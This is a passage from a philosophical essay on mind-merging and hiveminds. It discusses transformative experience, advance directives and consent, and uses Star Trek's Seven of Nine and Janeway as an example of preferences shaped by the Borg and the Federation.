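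In a published debate, *Should We Use Technology to Merge Minds?*, Danaher and Nyholm (2021) raise the possibility that fusing minds is what the philosopher L. A. Paul calls a transformative experience, one that nobody can rationally evaluate before having it. Parents say something similar about having children, but they can still say afterwards whether they regret it, whereas only the hive can give an opinion after people join a narrow hivemind.

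Zohny and Savulescu consider settling the matter beforehand with an advance directive, like a living will, that orders doctors to disconnect someone if the merger changes their core values. But the merged person may by then be happy with the new values and want to ignore the directive. Zohny and Savulescu do not think such documents can resolve this. Janeway faces the same difficulty with Seven of Nine, who left no directive because the Borg took her as a child. Seven protests that Janeway is denying her the right to choose her own fate. Janeway replies that the Borg took away Seven's ability to choose rationally, and that she will choose for Seven until it returns. Seven says this makes Janeway no different from the Borg. *Graph Minds* asks whether Seven had been in a sort of cult or was "on to something" before the Federation changed her mind. Her wishes cannot answer that question, because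 both the Borg and the Federation have shaped them.

Seven's later preference for freedom is therefore slightly suspect too, but she has lived both ways and could still go back. Zohny and Savulescu briefly imagine a couple who are one mind for most of the week and two people for a few hours, to ask whose wishes a doctor should follow if the merged mind wants antidepressants and the separate people don't. Such a schedule could also make consent much more reliable, because every week each person could compare the two lives, speak for themselves and refuse to merge again. But a hivemind that can separate into its members every week is not the narrow kind, so the people with the best evidence that they want to merge would be those who had not dissolved.
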